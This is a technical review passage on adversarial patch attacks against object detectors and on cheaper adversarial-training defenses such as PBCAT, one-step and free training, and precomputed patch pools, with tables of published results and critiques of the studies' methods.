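For the two clothing attacks, they rendered a 3D figure wearing the pattern in front of photographed backgrounds. All the attacks had full access to the detector they targeted. The table shows AP50, where higher is better.

| Detector | Training | PGDPatch | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 18.4 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
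| | Image-wide noise | 30.7 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| | PBCAT | 37.8 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 17.6 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | Image-wide noise | 26.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| | PBCAT | 27.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| | Image-wide noise | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | PBCAT | 32.7 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

PBCAT had the highest score in every comparison, with large gains on Faster R-CNN. Against AdvPatch, PBCAT led the best alternative to adversarial training, a patch-removal defense called Jedi, by 13 points. Jedi scored 64.4 in the paper's results, although the text describes another removal defense, with a score of 57.1, as the best alternative. No removal defense scored above 6 against either of the two clothing attacks.

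The results for the other detectors are more mixed. On FCOS under AdvPatch, PBCAT was only four points better than no defense. Li and colleagues emphasize its 28-point lead over training on image-wide noise, but that lead is mostly due to noise training making FCOS much more vulnerable to the attack. Under PGDPatch, the closest match to the patches used in training, PBCAT beat image-wide noise by just 1.1 points on FCOS and 0.7 on DN-DETR. The patches for these two detectors were smaller and could change pixels by only 32 levels, which may explain part of the difference from Faster R-CNN.

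The comparison with image-wide noise may also favor PBCAT slightly. Li and colleagues tested the Faster R-CNN that Li, Chen and Hu released, whose published recipe used four replays and a shorter training schedule. Longer training probably explains little of the gain, though, because doubling the schedule didn't make Li, Chen and Hu's detector more robust on Pascal VOC.

PBCAT hardly changed clean accuracy on people. On the Inria photographs, Faster R-CNN had an AP50 of 96.2 with ordinary training and 95.4 with PBCAT. But the pedestrians in these photographs are easy to detect, and Li and colleagues don't give clean scores for COCO as a whole. In Li, Chen and Hu's experiments, training with image-wide noise lowered Faster R-CNN's clean AP50 on COCO from 62.2 to 49.3. PBCAT uses the same noise and a similar recipe, so it may well lower clean accuracy on COCO by a similar amount.

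The attacks may not have found the worst patches either. Li and colleagues used the published settings for the three attacks on people and 200 steps for PGDPatch, and they don't report how the scores change with more steps or restarts. Rao and colleagues' patch-trained classifiers looked robust after 100 attack steps but much less robust after 1,000.

### Patches alone did not help

The most surprising result came when Li and colleagues built up PBCAT one part at a time on Faster R-CNN. The first two rows repeat the earlier results for comparison.

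| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Image-wide noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Selected sub-patches and noise (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

Training only on square patches gave an AP50 of 35.4 under AdvPatch, slightly worse than no defense. Training only on noise gave 56.1, even though AdvPatch is a patch attack. Adding patches to the noise raised the score by almost 17 points. The low-compute patches therefore helped only when combined with noise.

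Li and colleagues don't explain why the patches failed on their own. The patches may have been too weak, since they could shift pixels by only a quarter of the brightness range and got at most a few recycled steps per batch. Another possibility is that training on images that were mostly clean erased the resistance to noise that the detector got from its backbone. This assumes the experiment used the adversarially trained backbone, which seems likely.

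Training a detector on full PGD patches alone would help to separate these explanations. If that detector were robust, the recycled steps would be the problem, but if it also failed, the problem would be training on patches alone. Li and colleagues didn't run this comparison, so nobody knows how much robustness PBCAT gives up by recycling gradients. Free training closely matched PGD in Li, Chen and Hu's experiments, but that result applies only to noise.

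The nearest evidence comes from *Segment and Complete* (2021), in which Liu, Levine and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on COCO with 30-step PGD patches as a baseline for their own defense. Each epoch took 32 hours on ten RTX 2080 Ti GPUs, and they stopped after ten epochs because of the compute required. The run took about 3,200 GPU-hours, roughly nine times as many as PBCAT used, though on slower GPUs.

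Under new 100×100 patches, the detector's mAP was only 18.6, compared with 14.4 for an undefended one, and its mAP on clean images fell from 49.0 to 40.2. Liu and colleagues started from a detector with ordinary training and added no noise. Their experiment suggests that stronger patches alone would not have fixed PBCAT's patch-only version. But ten epochs may have been too few, and their setup differs from PBCAT's in too many other ways to settle the question.

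Selecting sub-patches by their gradients raised AP50 substantially and required no extra passes. When Li and colleagues kept a random half instead, AP50 fell from 77.6 to 59.0 under AdvPatch and from 60.2 to 14.2 under AdvTexture. The method is sensitive to its settings. Keeping 30% of the sub-patches instead of 50% lowered the AdvPatch score to 51.3, and keeping 70% lowered it to 63.0. Dividing each patch into single pixels instead of 64 sub-patches lowered the AdvTexture score to 20.4 but raised the AdvCaT score by three points.

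These swings are large, but the paper doesn't report how much the scores vary when the same training run is repeated. Its AdvTexture score for what appears to be the same PBCAT detector is 60.2 in the main results and 63.3 in the part-by-part experiment, while the other two scores are identical. A three-point difference doesn't affect the main conclusions, but it is a reason to be cautious about the smaller gaps. Li and colleagues also seem to have compared settings using the same attacks they report as the final test, which tends to make the chosen settings look better than they are.

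### When the attack has a different loss

Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* (2022) that free training would not work for an attack that tries to make objects vanish. A backward pass computes the gradients of one loss, and recycling them works if the attacker wants to raise the same loss that the trainer wants to lower. The vanishing attack optimizes a different loss, and training does not compute its gradients.

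In their experiments, they first attacked a detector for driving footage with universal noise that maximized the training loss. The noise made the detector report objects that didn't exist but did little to hide the real ones. They then changed the attack to minimize the loss for an empty label, as if the image contained no objects, and this suppressed all the detections. Training on the first attack might therefore prepare a detector for false detections but leave it open to vanishing attacks.

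PBCAT avoids the technical problem by using the training loss for its patches instead of trying to simulate a vanishing attack. AdvPatch is a useful test of whether this matters because it is designed to hide people. PBCAT raised AP50 under AdvPatch from 37.3 to 77.6 on Faster R-CNN and from 2.4 to 56.3 on DN-DETR, but by only four points on FCOS. Robustness to one loss can evidently carry over to an attack that uses another, though it doesn't always carry over well.

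The two goals also overlap more than the driving experiment suggests. Missing a real object raises a detector's training loss, so maximizing that loss can hide objects as well as create false ones. When Li, Chen and Hu attacked Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR by maximizing the classification part of the training loss, the detectors' two main kinds of error were missed objects and false detections in the background. Which kind is more common probably depends on the detector and the attack.

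Li and colleagues didn't train on patches aimed at hiding objects, so we can't tell from these results whether such patches would have protected the detectors better. Training on them could still keep some of the savings. The two losses need separate backward passes but can share a forward pass, so each update would take $F+2B$ instead of $F+B$. If forward and backward passes take equally long, that is 1.5 times the compute of ordinary training, but still less than the $2(F+B)$ needed with a separate attack step. Pavlitskaya and colleagues suggested adapting gradient recycling to different losses as future work, but used five-step PGD for their own training.

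## Five steps, one step or reused patches on driving footage

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained versions of one detector for driving footage with five attack steps per update, with a single step, and with patches made in advance. They then optimized new universal patches against each trained model, so the compute savings and remaining robustness can be compared on the same network and data.

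### The detector and the attack

The detector takes four camera images, half a second apart, and draws boxes around the cars and pedestrians in the last one. Each image first passes through its own convolutional layers. Later layers combine the four sets of features, and a final part similar to the YOLOv2 detector predicts the boxes. Using four images instead of two raised the average precision (AP) of a version that detected only cars from 52.2% to 73.2%.

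The main experiments used nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives. The training set had 52,060 sequences of four images, half of them mirrored copies, and the validation set had 5,569 sequences. The images measured 1024×576 pixels. The labels include 108,000 cars but only 48,000 pedestrians. The detector is much worse at finding pedestrians, so its mAP is only 27.55% even without an attack.

The patch measured 71×71 pixels, or about 1% of the image. Patches of 51×51 and 31×31 pixels were weaker. To make a universal patch, Pavlitskaya and colleagues started from random pixels and optimized them for 100 epochs on the 26,030 unmirrored sequences. One patch took 2.6 million sequence evaluations, compared with 160,000 image evaluations for one of Metzen and colleagues' test attacks. On nuScenes, the patches mostly worked by causing the model to detect cars that were not there.

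### Making five steps enough

For five-step patch training, Pavlitskaya and colleagues optimized a new patch for each training sequence and pasted it into all four images. They used Adam, an optimizer that divides each pixel's gradient by a running estimate of its size. In the first few steps, each pixel's value therefore changes by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size.

At Adam's usual learning rate of 0.001, five steps would change a pixel by about 0.5% of the brightness range, and the patch would still be random noise. Changing a pixel from black to white in five steps requires a rate of about 0.2. The researchers "drastically increased" the learning rate to make such short attacks work, but don't give the value. Metzen and colleagues' weak image-specific baseline used smaller steps.

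Five-step training took five times as long as standard training, slightly less than the factor of six from the cost formula.

The less compute-intensive alternative was a patch pool. Pavlitskaya and colleagues first optimized several universal patches against the undefended detector. They then trained a new detector, adding a randomly chosen patch from the pool with 50% probability at each training step. The patches stayed fixed during training, so this took about as long as standard training.

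That figure leaves out the compute needed to make the pool of patches. If each patch took the 100 epochs described for the test attack, it needed about half as many passes as a standard training run, which also had 100 epochs but twice as many sequences. Making eight patches would then cancel the saving over five-step training, even for a developer who already had an undefended detector to attack. The paper doesn't give the size of the pool.

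### Scores under new patches

The table shows mAP for the two-class nuScenes detector. The noise attack is also universal and can change each pixel by up to 5 of 255 brightness levels. The compute for the one-step model comes from the cost formula, and the compute for the reused patches excludes the pool.

| Training | Compute | Clean | New universal patch | New universal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
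| Standard | 1× | 27.55 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Five steps, patches | 5× | 28.69 | 17.95 | 7.02 |
| Five steps, noise | 5× | 27.10 | 12.83 | 25.78 |
| Reused patches | about 1× | 27.24 | 9.13 | 6.01 |
| One step, noise | 2× | 27.51 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

Reused patches gave about half the improvement of five-step patch training in a fifth of the training time. That is a good improvement for very little compute, but the detector still lost two thirds of its clean mAP under a new patch, while the five-step model lost a little over a third. None of the methods noticeably harmed clean performance on this dataset.

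Five-step training on noise also protected the detector from patches better than training on reused patches did, although it included no patches. This result may not be reliable, because it varied widely across the other detectors that Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained. The next table compares detectors under new universal patches, using AP for cars or mAP for both classes. It includes detectors trained on KITTI, a smaller driving dataset.

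| Dataset | Classes | Standard | Five steps, patches | Five steps, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Cars | 13.62 | 52.18 | 42.82 |
| KITTI | Cars and pedestrians | 4.36 | 44.18 | 27.90 |
| nuScenes | Cars | 6.20 | 61.89 | 3.51 |
| nuScenes | Cars and pedestrians | 0.98 | 17.95 | 12.83 |

Training on patches gave the highest score in every case. Training on noise helped in three cases, but on the nuScenes car detector it scored below the undefended model. The researchers tested reused patches only on the two-class nuScenes detector, so nobody knows whether the score for reused patches would vary as much. Clean performance also fell more on KITTI, where patch training lowered the car detector's AP from 74.82% to 66.47%.

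Pavlitskaya and colleagues used long test attacks, but they report no restarts and started every patch from random pixels. The trained detectors' scores may therefore be too high, as they were for Metzen and colleagues' shared-patch model when attacks used random starts. Each detector was also trained only once.

### Attacks on a single sequence

The five-step models trained on patches or noise made for one sequence at a time. Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested the same kind of attack on a single example sequence, running it for 1,000 steps. The noise removed every detection, even from a detector trained on noise. The patch was less effective, and the hardened detector still found several of the cars.

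The paper concludes that the trained models remain vulnerable to both kinds of attack. The evidence for noise is clear in this example, but for patches it is weak, because one sequence without a score gives little indication of how often such a patch would succeed. An attacker with a printed patch would usually need a universal one anyway, because the scene keeps changing as the car moves.

### The one-step model never saw a patch

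Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained their one-step model on image-wide noise, so its mAP of only 2.72% under a new patch doesn't test one-step patch training. The right comparison is with the five-step noise model, which kept an mAP of 25.78% under new noise. The one-step model kept 0.24%, less than the undefended detector, so one-step training failed even against the kind of perturbation it used.

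The researchers blame catastrophic overfitting. This is plausible, but a detector that had overfitted in this way would still resist one-step attacks, and they don't report whether theirs did. Without that result, it is hard to rule out that the training noise was too weak to teach the detector anything.

### Random starts and catastrophic overfitting

Researchers had long dismissed FGSM training as ineffective when Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived it with a small change. They added random noise $\eta$ to the image before taking the attack step:

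$$\delta=\operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\eta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big),\qquad \eta\sim\text{Uniform}[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon].$$

Wong and colleagues also shortened training by raising and then lowering the learning rate and by using lower-precision arithmetic. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with these speedups. The test attack could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels and used 50 steps and ten restarts.

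| Training | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 12.4 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random start, step of 8 levels | 12.3 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random start, step of 10 levels | 12.2 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random start, step of 16 levels | 12.1 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Free training, 8 replays | 20.9 | 78.4% | 46.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 68.8 | 82.5% | 50.7% |

In the two runs that ended at 0%, the model was fairly robust for a while, and then its accuracy under PGD suddenly collapsed. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Stopping training just before the collapse left the model with about 40% accuracy under attack, but only 71% clean accuracy.

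The random start apparently helps mainly by making the perturbation smaller on average, rather than by giving the model a wider variety of perturbations, as they had thought. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) removed that variety from ten-step PGD training by forcing every pixel change to the maximum, and the training worked just as well. FGSM without a random start also matched the random-start version when they shortened its step from 8 levels to 7 and stopped training both versions early.

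Step size matters because FGSM computes the gradient at one point and assumes it stays the same throughout the step. If the loss curves sharply, the gradient points the wrong way for most of the step, and the attack misses the most damaging perturbations. The model can then lower its training loss by making the loss surface more curved, which weakens the one-step attack without making the model robust. In one run, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

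A random start raised the largest perturbation that FGSM training could handle from 6 brightness levels to 9, but at 10 levels accuracy under attack was again 0%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, a penalty that keeps the gradients at nearby points similar, which prevented the collapse at larger perturbations but took extra compute.

This is a problem for one-step patches, which make far larger changes. On CIFAR-10, with brightness running from 0 to 1, noise of 10 levels in every color value has a length (the square root of the summed squares) of about 2.2. Changing the values in an 8×8 patch by half the brightness range on average gives a length of at least 6.9. The comparison is rough, because the loss may curve less in the directions a patch can use, but it suggests that a single large step is a poor way to make a patch from scratch.

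### Repairs for image-wide noise

*SORA* groups the many later fixes into categories that include added randomness, extra penalties and step sizes that adapt during training. One of the simplest is N-FGSM, which de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues introduced in *Make Some Noise* (2022). It adds stronger noise to the image before the attack step and doesn't clip the result afterward, which prevented the collapse even for large perturbations.

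Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, where a model learns to react to a hidden trigger. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every few batches and found that the collapse took about 75 batches. Moving from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% of the robustness. Minimizing the loss therefore did almost nothing to push the weights back.

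The running average of the weights stayed robust, so Pan tested the model with a ten-step attack after every epoch and reset the weights to the average when robustness fell. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none collapsed with it. The reset relies on a training method with extra loss terms and three forward passes per update, and it did not fix plain FGSM training.

A developer who tries one-step patch training could use the same kind of check if the test attack has enough steps. During one collapse, accuracy under a weak three-step attack rose to 86% while a ten-step attack was breaking the model.

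### When the attacker changes only a few pixels

Sparse perturbations resemble patches more than image-wide noise does, because the attacker may change only a small number of pixels but can set them to any value. Unlike the pixels of a patch, these pixels can be scattered anywhere in the image. Researchers call such changes $\ell_0$ perturbations, after a measure that counts changed pixels.

The usual training attack comes from *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024). It stores a new value and a score for every pixel, updates both using gradients, and changes only the pixels with the highest scores. Training with it normally takes 20 attack steps per model update.

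Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried to generate each training attack in one step. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker can change 20 of the 1,024 pixels. The test combines two gradient attacks with a random search, each running for up to 10,000 steps.

| Training | One step | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 0.0% | 36.2% |
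| With the TRADES loss | 31.0% | 61.7% |
| With TRADES, soft labels and added noise | 63.0% | 65.5% |

Plain one-step training failed completely because the one-step attack changed the wrong pixels. With faint noise, it fails because the attack step has the wrong size, and a weaker version of the same perturbation may fool the model. Zhong and colleagues tried weaker versions of their one-step perturbations, and the model still classified at least 69% of the images correctly. The long test attack reduced its accuracy to zero by changing almost entirely different pixels.

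Repairs that adjust the size of the perturbation therefore didn't help. Random starts failed, and GradAlign also ended at 0.0%. The loss surface was also unusually rough. When Zhong and colleagues compared the weight gradients from one-step and long attacks, the difference was more than 10,000 times larger for a single changed pixel than for the usual image-wide noise. Training on the wrong pixels therefore updates the model very differently from training on the right ones.

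Their solution was to smooth the loss with TRADES and soft labels. TRADES trains the model on the clean image and also pushes its prediction for the attacked image toward its prediction for the clean one. Soft labels replace the fixed correct answer with a running average of the model's own earlier predictions. Combined with random changes to extra pixels, as in N-FGSM, the two methods raised accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 63.0%. Training took 50 minutes, compared with 5 hours and 22 minutes for the 20-step version with the same improvements.

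The soft labels seem to matter most. Without them, training on a mixture of clean and attacked images reached only 2.6%. Ordinary label smoothing, which gives every wrong class the same small probability, stayed at 0.0%. The one-step method was also weaker on GTSRB traffic signs, where its better version scored 67.8%, compared with 77.6% for the best 20-step model.

Taking more steps doesn't always prevent collapse either. In the same experiments, 20-step training collapsed unless the attack on each image stopped as soon as it fooled the model. *Mind the box* (2021) describes a similar failure with a related kind of sparse perturbation. A model trained on ten-step attacks still resisted those attacks but lost almost all its accuracy under a stronger 100-step attack.

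### What this means for patches

Zhong and colleagues did not test patches and left them for future work. The earlier study tested them, but only with multi-step training. Zhong and Liu changed their attack so that the scores select the position of a whole patch instead of separate pixels. On CIFAR-10, a 5×5 patch placed where the attacker chose reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 1.7%. Accuracy was 26.7% for a model trained on scattered pixels and 55.9% for one trained on patches. With 14×14 patches on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the same two types of training gave 14.6% and 39.6%.

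Robustness to scattered pixels therefore carries over to patches only in part, and a developer can't use the fast sparse method unchanged. One-step training might still be easier on patches than on scattered pixels, because there are far fewer locations to choose from. A 5×5 patch has 784 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image, while there are more than $10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 separate pixels. The trainer can also place patches at random, so the single step only has to improve the pixels. Metzen and colleagues' one-step results suggest this can work if the patch is already strong.

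Anyone testing such a model should use more than gradient attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested two models trained with the 20-step sparse attack. They correctly classified 75–84% of the images under gradient attacks, but only 35–61% under a random search that ignored gradients. But for patches, the gradient attack was stronger. It reduced the accuracy of Zhong and Liu's patch-trained CIFAR-10 model to 56.0%, compared with 72.9% for the random search.

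## Patches made once before training

With a patch pool, developers optimize all of the patches against the undefended model before training, so the training updates need no attack steps. If each patch takes $c$ hours to make and the pool holds $N$ patches, the extra compute is $Nc$ hours, regardless of how many epochs the model trains for.

The saving comes from giving up the inner maximization. With a fixed pool $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N$, the training problem becomes

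$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,r}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(\theta,A(x,\delta_i,r),y\big)\Big].$$

The patches stay fixed while the weights adapt to them during training. On nuScenes, a pool of such patches gave about half the improvement of five-step patch training. How worthwhile this method is depends on how long the patches take to make and how much of the resistance remains when an attacker makes new ones.

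### Saving one patch at 25 stages

Lee, Na and colleagues introduced Incremental Patch Generation in *IPG*. Optimizing a single patch in the usual way against a YOLOv5 detector took them 49.4 hours on an RTX 4090, using 23,453 images, a fifth of the COCO training set. At that rate, a pool of 50 patches would take more than 100 days.

Their faster method never uses the whole collection at once:

1. Start with a 64×64 patch of random noise.
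2. Draw a random sample of about 550 images.
3. Optimize the patch on that sample for 200 epochs, lowering the learning rate from 0.2 to 0.001 along the way.
4. Save a copy of the patch.
5. Draw a new sample, reset the learning rate and continue from the same patch.

The patches are designed to hide objects by lowering the detector's confidence in them, averaged over random positions and transformations. Each image has the same small, independent chance of entering a sample, so sample sizes vary slightly. Lee and colleagues chose this scheme, called Poisson sampling, to keep the patches from depending on particular images, though drawing fresh images for each sample probably helps more than varying the sample size.

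Resetting the learning rate should keep the saved copies from being nearly identical, because the first few steps of each stage are large enough to overwrite the previous pattern.

The table compares the usual method with Incremental Patch Generation at four sample sizes. The attack success rate is the share of objects that the detector fails to find, averaged over the patches.

| Method | Images per sample | Patches | Total hours | Hours per patch | Attack success rate |
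|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | all 23,453 | 1 | 49.40 | 49.4 | 0.669 |
| Incremental | 550 | 25 | 112.55 | 4.5 | 0.600 |
| Incremental | 450 | 25 | 92.96 | 3.7 | 0.592 |
| Incremental | 350 | 25 | 74.65 | 3.0 | 0.584 |
| Incremental | 250 | 25 | 52.25 | 2.1 | 0.579 |

With 550 images per sample, each patch took 4.5 hours to make, about an eleventh of the usual time. Cutting the sample to 250 images halved that time and lowered the success rate by only two points. Making 25 patches at that sample size took barely longer than making one the usual way.

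The success rates make the methods look closer than they are, because they include objects the detector would have missed without an attack or missed because the patch covered them. In a later test on the same detector, patches of random noise had a success rate of 0.525. If that baseline applies here, optimizing a patch the usual way added about 14 points, while the incremental method added 7.5 points with 550 images and 5.4 with 250. The quick patches would then have roughly half the adversarial effect of the slow one, which may still be acceptable to a defender who needs many patches.

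Lee and colleagues also argue that their patches cover a wider range of the detector's weaknesses. They pasted the patches into identical images, extracted the detector's internal features and plotted them in two dimensions. The points for the incremental patches were more spread out than those for the usual ones. This is weak evidence, because the plotting method, t-SNE, preserves which points are neighbors much better than how far apart they are, and because the features came from the undefended detector. Only training on the patches can show whether they cover enough weaknesses to protect a model.

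### Old patches and new patches

For the training test, Lee and colleagues made 50 patches, which would take about 225 hours at the rate above. They describe sampling 2,345 training images "for 50 patches", which probably means 2,345 per patch, since 50 × 2,345 is almost exactly the size of the COCO training set, and half of their training data was clean and half patched. They tested the trained detector on the same patches, then on new ones made by running the attack against it.

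| Detector | Patches in the test | Attack success rate | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | the pool | 0.621 | 26.3% |
| Trained on the pool | the pool | 0.162 | 75.5% |
| Trained on the pool | new ones made against this detector | 0.588 | 30.0% |

Attack success fell by 46 points on the patches used in training but by only 3.3 points on new ones, so about 93% of the apparent gain did not carry over. The paper nevertheless concludes that the training significantly improves the detector's inherent robustness. Clean mAP fell only slightly, from 47.0% to 46.8%.

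The mAP of 75.5% is suspicious because it is far above the same detector's score on clean images, and covering part of an object with a patch should not make the object easier to find. The test images may have overlapped with the training images. Or the detector may have learned to treat a patch as a sign of an object underneath, which would work if the patches always sat on objects. This second explanation fits the results for random noise patches, whose success rate also fell, from 0.525 to 0.178, although the pool contained no pure noise.

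Training on patches made once beforehand would protect a detector only until an attacker optimized a new patch against it. Using an optimized patch instead of noise raised the attack's success rate by about 10 percentage points against the undefended detector, but by 41 points against the trained one. The optimized patch overcame almost all the protection against patches that the detector had gained from training.

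A fixed pool can produce such a gap for at least two reasons. The first is that the pool is small. A 64×64 color patch has 12,288 values, so 50 patches are a tiny sample of the possible patches. A large detector can lower its training loss by learning to recognize those 50 patterns without getting better at finding objects next to unfamiliar patches. The incremental method may make this easier, because each patch starts from the previous one and may share features with it.

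The other reason is that all the patches exploit weaknesses the detector had before training, while a new attack targets the ones it has afterward. Making new patches once may not be enough either. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, even detectors trained on several generations of patches recovered only part of their performance when they were attacked with the next generation.

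The test covers only one detector and one pool of 50 patches, so it can't show whether 500 or 5,000 patches would narrow the gap. It doesn't compare this pool with a pool of stronger patches that take longer to make, or with training on fresh patches at every update. The new patches also came from the incremental method, which makes weaker patches than the usual one, so a determined attacker could probably do better than 0.588.

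### A public dataset with 94 patches

Developers could save more compute by sharing one large pool of patches. Zheng and colleagues released a dataset of 94,000 images containing 94 universal patches, made with 13 attack methods against 11 object detectors. Eight of the methods produced a patch for every detector, 88 in total, and the other five methods produced the remaining six. Some patches look like colorful noise, while others look like a dog or a cartoon.

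Each patch appears in 1,000 images from COCO and the Inria pedestrian dataset. Zheng and colleagues put the patches meant to hide people on every person in the image, and put those meant to cause false detections at random positions in images without people. Software generated the labels automatically from the known patch positions.

Zheng and colleagues used the dataset to retrain defenses that look for patches, but did not retrain the detectors themselves. SAC, the defense from *Segment and Complete*, marks the pixels that belong to a patch and blacks them out. Ad-YOLO adds "patch" to the objects a detector can recognize, and NAPGuard uses a separate detector to find patches. The table shows the average precision for people before and after retraining. The first column of results averages five attack methods in the training data. The other two columns show AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, which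 they excluded from the training data.

| Defense | Five familiar attacks | AdvCloak | AdvTshirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61.0 → 73.9 | 4.2 → 71.3 | 34.3 → 64.5 |
| Ad-YOLO | 67.6 → 74.2 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 8.2 → 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 76.2 → 85.6 | 52.2 → 73.2 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

The average gain over all 21 combinations of attack and defense was 15.1 points, or 12.5 without SAC's 67-point improvement against AdvCloak. The gains against the two unseen attacks are encouraging because they can't come from memorizing those patches.

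The choice of dataset mattered a lot. Zheng and colleagues also retrained the defenses on two older datasets. GAP has 25 kinds of patches in 9,266 images, and training on it raised SAC's score against AdvCloak to 63.2. Apricot has 60 kinds but only 1,011 images, and training on it lowered NAPGuard's score against AdvCloak from 52.2 to 43.9. Having many kinds of patches evidently doesn't help much if each one appears in only a few images.

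However, the unfamiliar patches in this experiment are an easier test than the new patches in the *IPG* experiment. AdvCloak and AdvTshirt came from attack methods that the defenses had not seen, but their patches were optimized to fool ordinary detectors rather than the retrained defenses.

Zheng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on the defenses in their comparison. Against Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, they added the defense's output to the attacker's loss, so the patch had to hide both itself and the person from detection. Against SAC, they repeated the adaptive attack from the original SAC paper, which easily bypassed the defense. Among the defenses that detect or segment patches, only PAD remained largely unaffected.

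PAD relies on a large general-purpose segmentation model and needs no training on patches. It may be less resistant than it appears, because the attackers could not compute gradients through the segmentation model and had to work around it. The adaptive attacks don't appear to have targeted the retrained defenses, so it is unclear how much of the 15-point gain would remain against an attacker who knew about the retraining.

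### Mixing old patches into new ones

A pool would be harder to memorize if developers could keep adding patches to it for free. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Eigenpatches*, tried to do this by combining existing ones. They first optimized 375 patches to hide people from a small YOLOv7 detector. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation among the patches. A weighted sum of the first $k$ patterns $E_j$ approximates each patch:

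$$\hat{P}_i=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lambda_{i,j}E_j.$$

Choosing other weights $\lambda$ gives another patch, which takes a little arithmetic and no passes through the detector.

The combined patches were weaker than the originals. The detector's mAP was 71% without patches, and plain grey patches did not change it. The 375 originals lowered it to 35% on average. Patches rebuilt from eight patterns lowered it to 51%, just over half the original reduction, and those rebuilt from 256 patterns lowered it to 41%.

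Those were copies of existing patches. In a follow-up, *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024) drew the weights at random and trained detectors on the resulting weighted sums. They compared this with training on ten fixed patches and with using two kinds of neural network that learn to generate similar patches. The neural networks had no advantage over the weighted sums.

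When trained on only 585 photographs, the detectors learned to ignore the adversarial patches or even benefit from them, as YOLOv5 may have done in the *IPG* test. Plain grey patches still caused problems, which shows that the learned resistance was narrow. Bayer and colleagues suggest adding grey patches to the training data.

Mixing patches can't stop them from targeting old weaknesses, because a weighted sum contains only patterns already in the pool. A mixture that looks new may still exploit the same faults in the same undefended detector. Mixtures are more promising as starting points for further optimization, which Bayer and colleagues also propose. Metzen and colleagues found that a single attack step could be enough when the stored patch was already strong, so a few steps from a fresh mixture might give a useful patch with little compute.

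### A model that moves its camera

A fixed pool seems to have worked much better in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). But its model, REIN-EAD, has an advantage over an ordinary classifier because it can view an object from several angles before making a prediction.

REIN-EAD has two parts on top of an ordinary image network, which serves as its backbone. The perception model combines the current view with what it has kept from earlier views and makes a prediction. The policy model then chooses how to turn the camera. Face recognition uses up to 16 views. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by rewarding each movement that lowers the prediction loss:

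$$r_t=L(\hat y_{t-1},y)-\gamma L(\hat y_t,y),$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the prediction after view $t$ and $\gamma=0.95$ makes later improvements count slightly less. A patch that misleads the model from the front may be less convincing from the side, so the policy learns to look for views that correct the mistake.

The predecessor, *Embodied Active Defense* (EAD), used at most four views and trained on patches of random noise. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) drew every pixel value uniformly between 0 and 1. They wanted to avoid the compute of an inner attack, and they worried that patches from one attack method would leave the model open to others. They justified using noise by arguing that an unlimited number of random patches would eventually include every adversarial patch.

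Random patches can in principle include adversarial ones, but this has little practical value. Even an 8×8 color patch has 192 values, and the chance that a random patch comes within 0.1 of a particular adversarial patch in every value is at most $0.2^{192}$, or about 1 in $10^{134}$. In practice, the model trains only on noise. Each noise patch takes almost no compute to generate, but Yang and colleagues consider the approach compute-intensive overall because the model needs so many samples before enough of them are adversarial.

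Training with noise patches still helped EAD. An adaptive attack meant to make the system mistake one person for another succeeded 15.6% of the time without patches in training and 8.3% with them. By contrast, noise patches gave Rao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier almost no protection. EAD probably benefited more because it could learn to discount a view with something strange in it and rely on the others.

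### A pool made in 20 minutes

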